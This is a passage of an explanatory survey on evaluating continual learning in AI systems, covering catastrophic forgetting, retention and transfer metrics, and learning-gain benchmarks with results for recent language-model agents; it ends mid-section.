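# Testing whether AI systems keep learning over a long sequence of related levels

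## What it means to test learning instead of ability

In AI research, continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences and retaining the lessons in a usable form. A new bookkeeper, for example, works faster in the tenth week than in the first, largely because they can draw on the previous nine weeks. Tests of AI systems have usually not measured this kind of improvement. In a typical single-shot test, the tester sets a problem, scores the answer, and erases whatever the system learned before setting the next problem, so the test measures what the system can do from a fresh start. In a sequence test, the system keeps what it has learned, and the tester checks whether its work improves on later tasks.

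Resetting was sensible because it makes the order of the problems irrelevant and matches the way companies have released language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots and software agents. Companies train a model, freeze it, and put the frozen copy into use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that when a government institute tests such a model for dangerous capabilities, the result holds until the developer's next update because the model stays fixed. A system that keeps learning in use can change between updates.

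A single-shot test and a sequence test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two systems. In an invented example, systems A and B each do ten equally hard bookkeeping jobs for a firm whose accounts follow some odd house rules. A scores 60% on every job, while B scores 40% on the first and climbs steadily to 80% on the tenth. Both average 60%, so the average doesn't show B's improvement. A single-shot test is more misleading because the tester resets B before each job. B can't use the house rules it has worked out, so it scores about 40% every time, twenty points below A. In a sequence test, B overtakes A on the sixth job and finishes twenty points ahead. The better system for the firm depends on how many jobs it has to give out.

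Rising scores don't prove that a system is learning, because the later jobs may have been easier. A high total doesn't prove it either. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Learning Bench* that a generally strong system can score high without learning anything, and still outscore a weaker system that does improve.

### Levels, curricula and forgetting

An environment is one game or task world with its own rules. It usually has several levels, each of which ends when its goal is reached. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small puzzle games without instructions, every environment has at least six levels. A curriculum is an order of tasks chosen so that the earlier ones prepare for the later ones. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, uses a simple curriculum in which the agent practises two related basic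 tasks before it tries an advanced one. A basic task joins two elementary actions, and an advanced task joins four.

Learning new things can damage old skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, traces the discovery to 1989, when research on neural networks showed that training on one task after another could overwrite earlier knowledge, because all the tasks share the same internal numbers. A sharp loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Retention is how well a system still does the earlier tasks after learning the later ones.

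Plasticity is the ability to learn something new, and it can decline over a long sequence. It conflicts with retention, because a system can avoid forgetting by never changing. Testers therefore tend to report both. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026), for instance, scores each update by the improvement on the current task and the average change on earlier tasks.

Two more terms describe how tasks affect one another. Forward transfer is the help an earlier task gives with a later one, as when someone who knows Spanish picks up Italian faster. Backward transfer is the effect of a later task on an earlier one. Studying Italian may improve the person's Spanish grammar, or it may make them mix Italian words into their Spanish, which is negative backward transfer and amounts to forgetting.

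### Where a language model can keep what it learns

A system built on a language model has three main places to put a lesson: the model's weights, its context, and external notes.

The weights are the numbers, billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. To learn in its weights, the system has to train further, repeatedly calculating how to shift each number to make the desired output more likely and then shifting it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the advantages and drawbacks. The system can use a lesson stored in the weights without looking it up, and the lesson may carry over to cases unlike the one it came from. But storing it takes a lot of computation, nobody can easily find or delete a single lesson afterwards, and repeated updates bring back the danger of catastrophic forgetting.

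A model's context is the text it can use while it works: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its own actions. Improvement that comes from this text, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. It is immediate and can be very good, but it ends with the session. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a complicated conversation but forget it by the next morning. A context of 128,000 tokens (word fragments) holds about as much as a 300-page book, but a model may start to overlook things long before the text reaches that limit. When the context is full, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version so that the model can continue. The shorter version may leave out an important detail.

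External notes are files, databases or collections of reusable procedures that outlast the session. The harness, the software around a model that decides what it sees, remembers and can do, fetches them back into the context when they seem relevant. Notes are easy to read and correct. Their weakness is retrieval. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes a "functional forgetting" in which the record is still there but has sunk so far down the search results that the agent never sees it. (It also counts a fourth place, saved copies of the model's internal activity, which only that same model can use.)

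Older research mostly studied learning in the weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds three assumptions running through the field: learning happens before release, it is stored in the weights, and it comes from gradient-based training, the step-by-step adjustment of weights just described. Newer work drops one or more of these assumptions. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) keeps the model frozen and treats the harness as the thing that learns. A test that covers both traditions has to look at behaviour, because two systems may show the same improvement but store it in different places.

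### Repeats, streams and compounding levels

The simplest sequence is the same task repeated. *CLIN* (2023), an early language agent from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote lessons to a memory between attempts at simulated science tasks such as growing a plant. On repeated attempts at one task in one environment, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from its own reflections, by 23 percentage points. Carrying its memory into new environments raised its first-attempt performance by 4 points, and carrying it to new tasks raised it by 13. The first figure compares two agents and the other two compare CLIN with itself, so the gains are not directly comparable. It is still right to test repetition and transfer separately, because an agent that does better on its twentieth attempt may have learned how plants grow or only which actions work in that environment.

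A stream of tasks makes such memorising less useful if the tasks really are related. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk on evaluation, gives the example of unrelated problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, set one after another. Each problem is written to stand alone, so solving the fourth gives no particular reason to do better on the fifth. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. It compared streams with no guarantee of reusable work to streams planned so that later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones. Differences between memory designs hardly showed on the unplanned streams and were clearer on the planned ones.

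Streams now include many kinds of tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains, ordered by difficulty and by how much they allow skills to be reused. It finds that working through them in sequence generally helps, but that the size of the benefit varies widely between models. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a whole round of machine-learning research, in which the agent forms hypotheses, runs code and picks a final solution on a fixed budget.

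In a stream, however, an agent that has learned nothing can usually still attempt task ten and do as well as it would have on the first day. Compounding levels prevent this because they come in a fixed order, and each one needs rules from earlier levels and adds something new. In a puzzle game, for example, level one might teach that blocks slide until they hit a wall, and level two might add water that dissolves red blocks. On level three, the player might have to get a block to the far side of a pool, which means choosing one that isn't red and working out where it will stop. A player who has forgotten the sliding rule by then is stuck, or has to rediscover it on a level that wasn't designed to teach it.

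Small chances of losing a rule also add up. If a system has a 90% chance of carrying each rule forward, independently of the others, and level six draws on five earlier rules, it reaches that level with all five only about 59% of the time. Compounding levels are the most demanding kind of sequence because the system has to learn each rule, keep it, and combine it with the others, and a failure at any of these can end the run.

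*Continual Learning Exam* applies a similar structure to office work. It has 120 tasks, each a ladder of five assignments, or levels, within one job, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best of 17 configurations, the agent Claude Code running the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and completed 28 ladders (23.3%). On the other 92, it passed between one and two levels on average. The locking rule partly explains this average, because every level above a failed one counts as failed whether or not the agent could have done it. Testers can also start partway up a ladder if they supply the necessary files, which suggests that some of what carries over between levels is files rather than skill.

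### How learning became the thing to test

The theoretical case for testing learning owes much to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can infer that they have a general ability to learn. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have done the learning. The paper therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill across a range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it already knows. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one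 that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

The definition's main strength is that it specifies the quantities a tester has to control. It is harder to apply to a model trained on much of the internet, because nobody knows exactly how much prior knowledge to allow for. Chollet therefore used puzzles that rest only on very basic notions, such as objects and simple geometry. However, the first test built on the definition was still single-shot. It was a collection of separate grid puzzles, each with a handful of worked examples to learn from and nothing to carry over to the next.

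The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more practical argument in the June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel (2025) argued that language models were hard to use as employees because they did not improve on the job. Patel estimated having spent over a hundred hours building small tools to edit transcripts and choose clips. The models did passably from the start but got no better. Patel compared teaching them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first wrong note and giving written advice to the next. Models did pick up an editor's preferences within a session, but lost them when it ended. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work.

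This is testimony about mid-2025 models, not a measurement, and others drew different conclusions from it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical about many of the obstacles. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a series of posts on AI safety, agrees that the ability matters but argues that major advances may not need a breakthrough in it, and that early forms already exist in the instruction files that coding agents keep. Settling this dispute requires measuring how much a given system improves with experience, which single-shot scores cannot show.

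### What counts as continual learning, and what to score

A test also needs a definition of continual learning. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* sets a low threshold, counting an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates while in use. Its effectiveness is then a matter of degree and depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently it gains useful knowledge from those updates, and whether it avoids catastrophic forgetting. Asawa makes effectiveness part of the definition, describing continual learning as "sample-efficient online learning" that stays stable over long horizons. Sample-efficient means learning from few examples, and online means learning while the system is working.

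A coding agent that writes itself a page of notes after every job but never improves as a result is a continual learner under the looser definition, though a bad one, and not a continual learner under Asawa's. The looser definition is useful for safety work, where an agent that keeps changing after its tests is a concern whether or not it improves. Asawa's is more useful for designing a test, because an agent's documentation can show whether it updates, but finding out whether it learns quickly and stays stable takes an experiment. Both definitions allow what the agent learns to be stored in weights, context or notes.

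Neither definition specifies how to score a system at the end of the sequence, and there are three views on how to do it. One, which grew out of research on forgetting, is to score retention by giving system B the first bookkeeping job again after the tenth and checking whether it can still do it. Another, which *Continual Learning Bench* adopts, is to score the gain from experience, which is B's 80% on the last job minus the 40% it would have scored with its memory wiped. The third, which is closest to Chollet's view and is the basis of *ARC-AGI-3*, is to score efficiency on levels that build on each other, by counting how many actions a system takes before it has worked out the rules and can use them.

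## The case for scoring what a system retains

Machine-learning researchers have long judged a continual learner by what it can still do at the end of a sequence. They argue that a tester should measure retention first, because learning cannot accumulate if each new lesson erases the last. The argument goes back to an experiment with simple addition.

### Ones and twos

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. They first trained it on the seventeen sums that add one to a digit or a digit to one, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the seventeen sums involving a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the ones had dropped to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none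 of them right.

People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more slowly. In an earlier experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task more like this one, it again lost the old pairs abruptly. Other researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in a network, but had often described the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

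The network uses the same weights for both sets of sums. Training on the twos moves the weights to values that suit the twos, without checking whether the ones still come out right, and even a small move can make the old answers wrong. Separating the two sets inside the network reduces the damage, but it also makes the network worse at generalising to cases it hasn't seen, because generalisation relies on shared weights. French reports that networks with less overlap between their internal patterns forgot less and generalised worse.

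French concludes that a network with this problem can't learn as people do, one thing after another without constantly reviewing old material. But researchers in this tradition have always wanted more than storage. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) name two goals, quick adaptation and memory consolidation. By consolidation they mean building knowledge general enough to reuse on harder tasks, which a system has to do when each level builds on earlier ones.

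### The accuracy matrix

Most early papers on learning a sequence of tasks reported only the average performance across all the tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a fuller record. Each time the system finishes training on a task, the tester measures its accuracy on every task in the sequence, including those it hasn't reached. The results form a matrix R, in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The invented example below has three tasks, and an untrained system would score 0.10 on each by chance.

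| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The diagonal (0.90, 0.88, 0.86) gives the score on each task just after the system has trained on it. Entries below the diagonal show what survives later training, and entries above it show what the system can do on tasks it hasn't yet practised. For a sequence of T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compute three numbers from the matrix, with b(i) standing for the score of an untrained network on task i:

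- Average accuracy = (1/T) × the sum of R(T,i) over all tasks. In the example this is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.86) / 3 = 0.753.
- Backward transfer = (1/(T−1)) × the sum of R(T,i) − R(i,i) over every task but the last. Task 1 fell by 0.30 and task 2 by 0.08, which gives −0.19.
- Forward transfer = (1/(T−1)) × the sum of R(i−1,i) − b(i) over every task but the first. Before any training on it, task 2 stood 0.10 above chance and task 3 stood 0.20 above chance, which gives 0.15.

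Backward transfer can be misleading on its own. A system that learned nothing would have 0.10 in every cell and a backward transfer of zero, which looks like perfect retention. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore put average accuracy first and use the two transfer scores to choose between systems whose averages are close.

Their own experiments show why the numbers should be read together. One test had twenty tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different fixed angle. An ordinary network that saw each image once finished with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes over each task, the average fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. These figures imply that the average score just after training on a task rose from about 0.61 to about 0.81. With the extra passes, the network learned each task better but forgot more of the earlier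 ones. The same network reached 0.89 when it got five passes over the same images in mixed order, so it was capable of learning the material.

Giving each task its own small network eliminated forgetting, but average accuracy after one pass was only 0.56. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, GEM, keeps some examples from each earlier task and adjusts any weight change that would increase the error on them. After one pass, its average accuracy was 0.86 and its backward transfer was +0.05, meaning that training on later tasks slightly improved performance on earlier ones.

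### Shuffled pixels and split digits

Many of the standard tests use MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. In permuted MNIST, the tester picks a random rearrangement of the pixels and applies it to every image in a task. Each new rearrangement makes another task, so the number of possible tasks is practically unlimited. In split MNIST, the tester divides the digits into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Researchers split larger collections the same way. The GEM experiments divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of a hundred kinds of object, into twenty tasks of five kinds each.

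A split test can be easy or very hard depending on what the system has to answer at the end. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three cases. Suppose the network has trained on all five pairs of digits and the tester now shows it a 7. In task-incremental learning, the tester also tells the network that the digit is from the pair 6 and 7, so it only has to choose between them. In domain-incremental learning, the tester doesn't identify the pair, and the network must say whether the digit is the first or second member, which here means telling even from odd. In class-incremental learning, the network must pick the right digit out of all ten.

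van de Ven and Tolias ran the same methods through all three. Their average accuracies on split MNIST include these:

| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Deep generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| All tasks' data together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

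Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight matters to the earlier tasks and penalises changes to those that matter most. It appears to prevent almost all forgetting when the test specifies which pair of digits an image belongs to. Without that information it scores 20%, about what a network would get if it recognised the last two digits and missed the other eight. Deep generative replay trains a second network to imitate the earlier images and mixes these imitations into the new training data. It does well in every case.

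Differences in scenario and tuning help explain why researchers had reported contradictory results for the same method. Van de Ven and Tolias tried penalties several orders of magnitude larger than usual for elastic weight consolidation, and got good task-incremental scores where several others had not. Their scenarios assumed clear boundaries between tasks during training, but later work extended them to tasks that blend into one another, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

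These image sets are weak tests of whether a system accumulates skill, because they give it few chances to use what it learned earlier. Learning to tell 0 from 1 helps little with telling 2 from 3, and knowing one arrangement of the pixels is useless once they are shuffled again. The tests can still detect the loss of an old skill.

### Robot tasks that should help one another

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Continual World* that the field had focused too much on forgetting, and they built a test from related tasks. A simulated robot arm practises ten tasks, including hammering, closing a window and unplugging a peg, for a million steps each, and then goes through the same ten again.

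Their forward transfer differs from the 2017 version. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato examine the system on a task before it has practised it. Wołczyk and colleagues look at how fast it improves during practice and compare that with a fresh network learning the same task from scratch. Someone who knows Spanish might fail an Italian exam before the first lesson and still learn Italian unusually fast, which only the comparison of learning speeds would detect. If A is the average success rate over the whole practice period in the sequence, and B is the average for the fresh network, then

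forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B).

If B is 50% and A is 60%, the score is 0.2. If A is 40% instead, the score is −0.2, which means the system would have performed better without its earlier experience.

Four of the methods they tried produced the following results, where forgetting is the fall in success rate between the end of practice on a task and the end of the sequence:

| Training method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
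|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

Both penalty methods almost eliminated forgetting, yet they learned new tasks more slowly than a network trained from scratch. If scored only on retention, they would look nearly perfect. PackNet, which freezes a share of the network's weights after each task, avoided this slowdown, but it needs the number of tasks in advance and a label for the current one. Its forward transfer of 0.19 was also well below the 0.46 that Wołczyk and colleagues estimated from the best single earlier task in each case.

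In the second round, forward transfer dropped from 0.32 to 0.08 with no protection and from 0.21 to 0.17 with PackNet, even though the arm had already practised every task and should have improved faster than before. Wołczyk and colleagues mention loss of plasticity as one possible cause.

They also ran sequences of three tasks in which practice on the first normally helps with the third. An interfering second task reduced this benefit, even for methods designed to prevent forgetting. They conclude that learning new tasks faster is as good a reason to preserve old skills as being able to repeat old tasks. This is a stronger case for retention than the image tests make, because losing a skill slows learning later in the same sequence.

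### Passing the test by starting over

The most damaging criticism of the image tests came from a method that was not designed to learn continually. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020), short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", stored a limited number of examples as they arrived, keeping the classes balanced. At test time, it trained a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone.

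GDumb beat many methods that researchers had designed specifically for these tests. On a class-incremental split of CIFAR-10, a set of images of ten kinds of object, it scored 61.3% with a thousand stored images, while the best dedicated method in the same comparison scored 49.3% and GEM scored 17.5%. On split MNIST with 500 stored images, it scored 91.9%, about four points above the next-best method. In a separate comparison, GDumb trained in 60 seconds, while GEM took 5,238 seconds on a faster graphics processor.

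Each of GDumb's networks starts from random weights, so nothing an earlier network learned can carry over to a later one. A high final accuracy on these tests is poor evidence that a system has built on its experience. It may only show that a few hundred well-chosen pictures are enough to learn all the classes from scratch. Prabhu and colleagues also object to the usual measures of forgetting, because these assume sharp boundaries between tasks and stop working when classes overlap in time.

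GDumb lost some of the comparisons. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty class-incremental tasks, it scored 24.1%, while a method called BiC scored 46.9%. It also trailed the best methods in some task-incremental tests, such as one on CIFAR-100 where it scored 60.3% and the top method scored 68.5%. Prabhu and colleagues say they have not solved the general problem.

Defenders of the tradition can reply that GDumb preserves data rather than skill, which works only when the data are few, storable and quick to relearn. Privacy rules may forbid keeping old examples. Retraining is also too expensive for many users of large models. Bell and colleagues cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for training a model on the scale of GPT-4.5. By this argument, retention is still worth measuring, but testers have to limit storage and computation so that a system can't retrain from scratch.

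The reply holds for some of the methods that GDumb beat, such as elastic weight consolidation, which stored no examples. But others, including GEM, could store as many as GDumb did and made worse use of them. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) later found in *RanDumb* that, in the setting they tested, deep networks trained continually on a stream ended up with worse representations of images than a fixed random transformation, despite years of work on preventing forgetting.

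### Retention in language models

These experiments used small networks that began with no knowledge. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it learns a new task, which should make it less prone to forgetting. French describes work from the 1990s in which first training a network on random samples from a highly regular subject eliminated catastrophic forgetting when it later learned more about that subject.

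Researchers have mostly kept the 2017 measures for language models. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists forgetting rates and knowledge transfer among the essential metrics. *Turning Back Without Forgetting* (2026) reports average performance, forward transfer and backward transfer on two common test suites: SuperNI, a varied collection of language tasks, and a sequence of fifteen text-classification tasks.

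*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) keeps all three formulas and adds two measures to avoid mistaking a failure to learn for good retention. Learning accuracy is the average of the diagonal, which is 0.88 in the worked example above. Immediate adaptation gain is how much training on a task improves the system's score on it. In the example, the score on task 3 rises from 0.30 to 0.86, a gain of 0.56.

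Losses from forgetting can still be large. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 on a series of tasks and measured a backward transfer of −18.5% with ordinary training. Most of the loss came from one step, in which training on medical questions lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, by 32.5 points. Choosing the training examples more carefully reduced that drop to 2.5 points and brought backward transfer to −4.3%.

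Comparing such figures across papers is risky because the same name can refer to different calculations. To measure forward transfer, *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) tests the model on a task before training on it and compares the result with the untrained model's. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that kind of comparison and also one with a model trained only on that task. A system can easily score better than the untrained model but worse than the model trained only on that task. The sign can also differ. In *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026), a lower backward transfer means less forgetting, the reverse of the 2017 convention.

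Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, go further and drop the task average. They argue that facts aren't interchangeable, so remembering one president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They ask a model the same questions before and after a stage of training, and count answers that go from right to wrong (forgetting) separately from those that go from wrong to right (backward transfer).

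Suppose a model gets 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, but a tenth of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right. The average hasn't moved, although one question in ten has been lost. Some of those changes will be luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and estimate forgetting by chance as

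[(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after).

In the example, this is (0.30 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.03, which leaves 7% of the questions as real forgetting. The same correction leaves 7% as real gains.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost thirty combinations of model and training, on twelve public benchmarks. The training ranged from specialising a model in code or mathematics to teaching it to follow instructions or reason at length. Forgetting was generally low to moderate. The worst losses were often in culture and factual knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved a good deal. They note that this is far less forgetting than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect. The Qwen3 result is compatible with theirs, since training a model on one narrow subject after another is probably a harder test of retention than developers' usual methods. A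 retention score from an artificial sequence may therefore be a poor guide to forgetting in the models people actually use.

Some of the measured forgetting may also not be real. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in code might answer a question about an American president and then continue with lines of code, which made its answer hard to extract. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies the related problem of spurious forgetting, in which a model seems to have lost knowledge that it still has.

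Work on compositional tasks suggests a way to test retention without returning to the old tasks. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* ends its sequence with a task that combines the earlier ones. It calculates forward transfer only on that task, by comparing how fast the system learns it after the sequence with how fast it is learned from scratch. Forgetting slows the system down because it has to relearn component skills it could otherwise reuse. The same delay would appear if the system remembered every component but couldn't combine them.

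## The case for scoring the gain from experience

A good retention score shows that a system still has its old skills, but not that they have helped it with anything new. Since a capable model can score well without learning anything, Continual Learning Bench (Asawa et al.) and AgentCL (Shu et al.) argue that a test of learning should score only the improvement that earlier experience causes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has applied the same idea to a board game. Its launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), argues that a system that can learn unfamiliar work on the job would be useful even if it started badly.

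### The run without experience

Learning gain is a system's performance with prior experience minus the performance of the same system without it. On any one task in a sequence,

gain = score with experience − score without it.

The second score comes from a control run, in which the tester gives the system the same task, tools and instructions but wipes everything it kept from earlier tasks. In the bookkeeping example, system B scores 40% on any job with its memory wiped. It gained 40 points on the tenth job and 20 on average, while system A gained nothing.

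Subtracting B's first score from its last can mismeasure what B gained from experience, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the tenth job involves a shoebox of unlabelled receipts, and B scores 50% on it with its memory and 20% without. That 50% is only 10 points above its score on the first job, but its experience added 30. Subtracting the control run's score on the same job avoids this problem, because both runs include the same receipts.

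To combine tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without it) / (maximum possible − average without it).

For B this is (60 − 40) / (100 − 40), or one third. Wołczyk and colleagues used a formula of the same form to measure forward transfer between robot tasks. In education research, Richard Hake had already used it in a 1998 survey of physics students.

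Other testers remove the experience differently. *EmbodiedCLBench* has the agent try each of its 100 advanced tasks with and without prior practice. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) used a control agent that never updates its memory. Over 27 streams of code-repair tasks in random order, an agent that filed its lessons by type of task averaged 0.055 above this control and 0.063 above an agent with one shared memory. The agent with shared memory therefore scored slightly below the control, probably because a lesson from one kind of repair can mislead an agent on another. Comparing only the two memory designs would not have shown that the shared memory lowered the score.

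Testers also have to decide where in a task to look for the gain. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* looks at how well the agent starts, how it explores, and what it ends up with. Experience may give an agent a much better start without improving its final result, if the same agent without experience has enough time to catch up.

### Six tasks with something to discover

Wiping a system's memory doesn't affect its performance if the memory held nothing useful. Asawa and colleagues therefore admit a task to their benchmark only if it meets three conditions. Systems must start well below the maximum score, the problems must share a hidden structure that a model couldn't know from its general training, and feedback from earlier problems must reveal some of this structure. These conditions rule out stringing together problems from existing benchmarks. Two or three experts in each task's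 field also checked that the task was realistic and that memory would help.

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. For example, the table g2_reviews holds the electronics reviews, and the column vrf records whether a purchase was verified. Electronics prices are in cents, while all other prices are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores the fraction of those queries it didn't use. An agent that already knows the names can count the verified electronics purchases with one query and score 0.93. If it needs three more queries to find the names, it scores 0.73.

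After question 20, the database changes. Among other things, it gains a column of updated electronics prices alongside the old one. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier will keep using the outdated prices. Asawa presents this as a test of whether an improvement lasts when the environment changes.

The six tasks contain 301 problems in total:

| Task | Length | What a system can learn | What earns a high score |
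|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 questions | What the obscure names and formats mean | Correct answers with few queries |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied frequencies accurately |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the code is and how to test it | Working fixes in few steps |
| Survival forecasts | 20 datasets from five studies | How patients' traits affect survival of a fictional disease | Beating the study's overall average |
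| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit per hand |
| Sales forecasts | 12 yearly rounds | Growth rates by product and city | Small forecasting errors |

Two of the poker opponents come back later in the sequence, so that task tests retention as well.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems that combined five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with several ways of keeping experience. The simplest was in-context learning, which left the whole history in the model's context. In the notepad version, the model kept structured notes. Mem0 extracted memories automatically and retrieved the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE maintained a playbook that it updated after every problem. The other two were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The researchers ran every system except Codex through each sequence five times, reordering the problems where the task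 allowed.

### Where experience helped and where it hurt

The table gives seven of the twelve results. Gain compares each system with its own memory-free control, while reward compares every system with GPT-5.4 without memory. Reward therefore also reflects each system's initial ability.

| System | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
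| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| In-context learning, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| In-context learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Every system gained something on average, but even the best achieved only about a quarter of the improvement available to it. The order of the top two systems is uncertain because the online leaderboard of Asawa and colleagues gives slightly different figures and shows them tied on gain, at 0.241. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, and the same companies have since replaced them.

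Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, and for the notepad, which gained less than plain context with both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The result is less clear for Mem0, because its gain with GPT-5.4 was almost identical to that of plain context and both figures had wide margins of error.

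The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In radio monitoring, a system without memory reports only the channels that are active in the current scan. Every system's control run scored about 20 out of a possible 90 points. GPT-5.4 with its full history reached 46, because it could keep a silent channel on its map. Sales forecasting also showed clear learning, usually by the third round. In the survival task, even the system with the best score showed no gain, although the experts had judged the task learnable.

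In poker, five of the twelve systems won less money with memory than without it. The worst case was Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, which won about 317 big blinds (a standard minimum bet) over the 120 hands when it treated each hand separately and about 115 when it kept notes. Good notes should have helped, because the three opponents play by rigid rules. For example, one calls every bet, so bluffing against it is pointless.

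Some of the smaller poker losses may be noise. Asawa and colleagues ran the control only once for each system and task, and their margins of error for gain in a single task are the same as those for reward, so they leave out the uncertainty in the control. That uncertainty could be large. Without memory, the five systems that used GPT-5.4 won between 65 and 142 big blinds, and both luck and their different harnesses may explain part of this spread. Mem0's loss of 17 big blinds is small compared with the spread, but the notepad's loss of 202 is harder to attribute to noise.

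### Overreacting and failing to react

The failures show that a system can keep information and still not learn from it. In the sales task, one agent's forecast scored 0.945, and the agent concluded that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It flattened its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years, which scored 0.936. It then decided that it had predicted too few, so it forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. By then it had been through about nine rounds, but it gave the latest result more weight than everything it had seen before.

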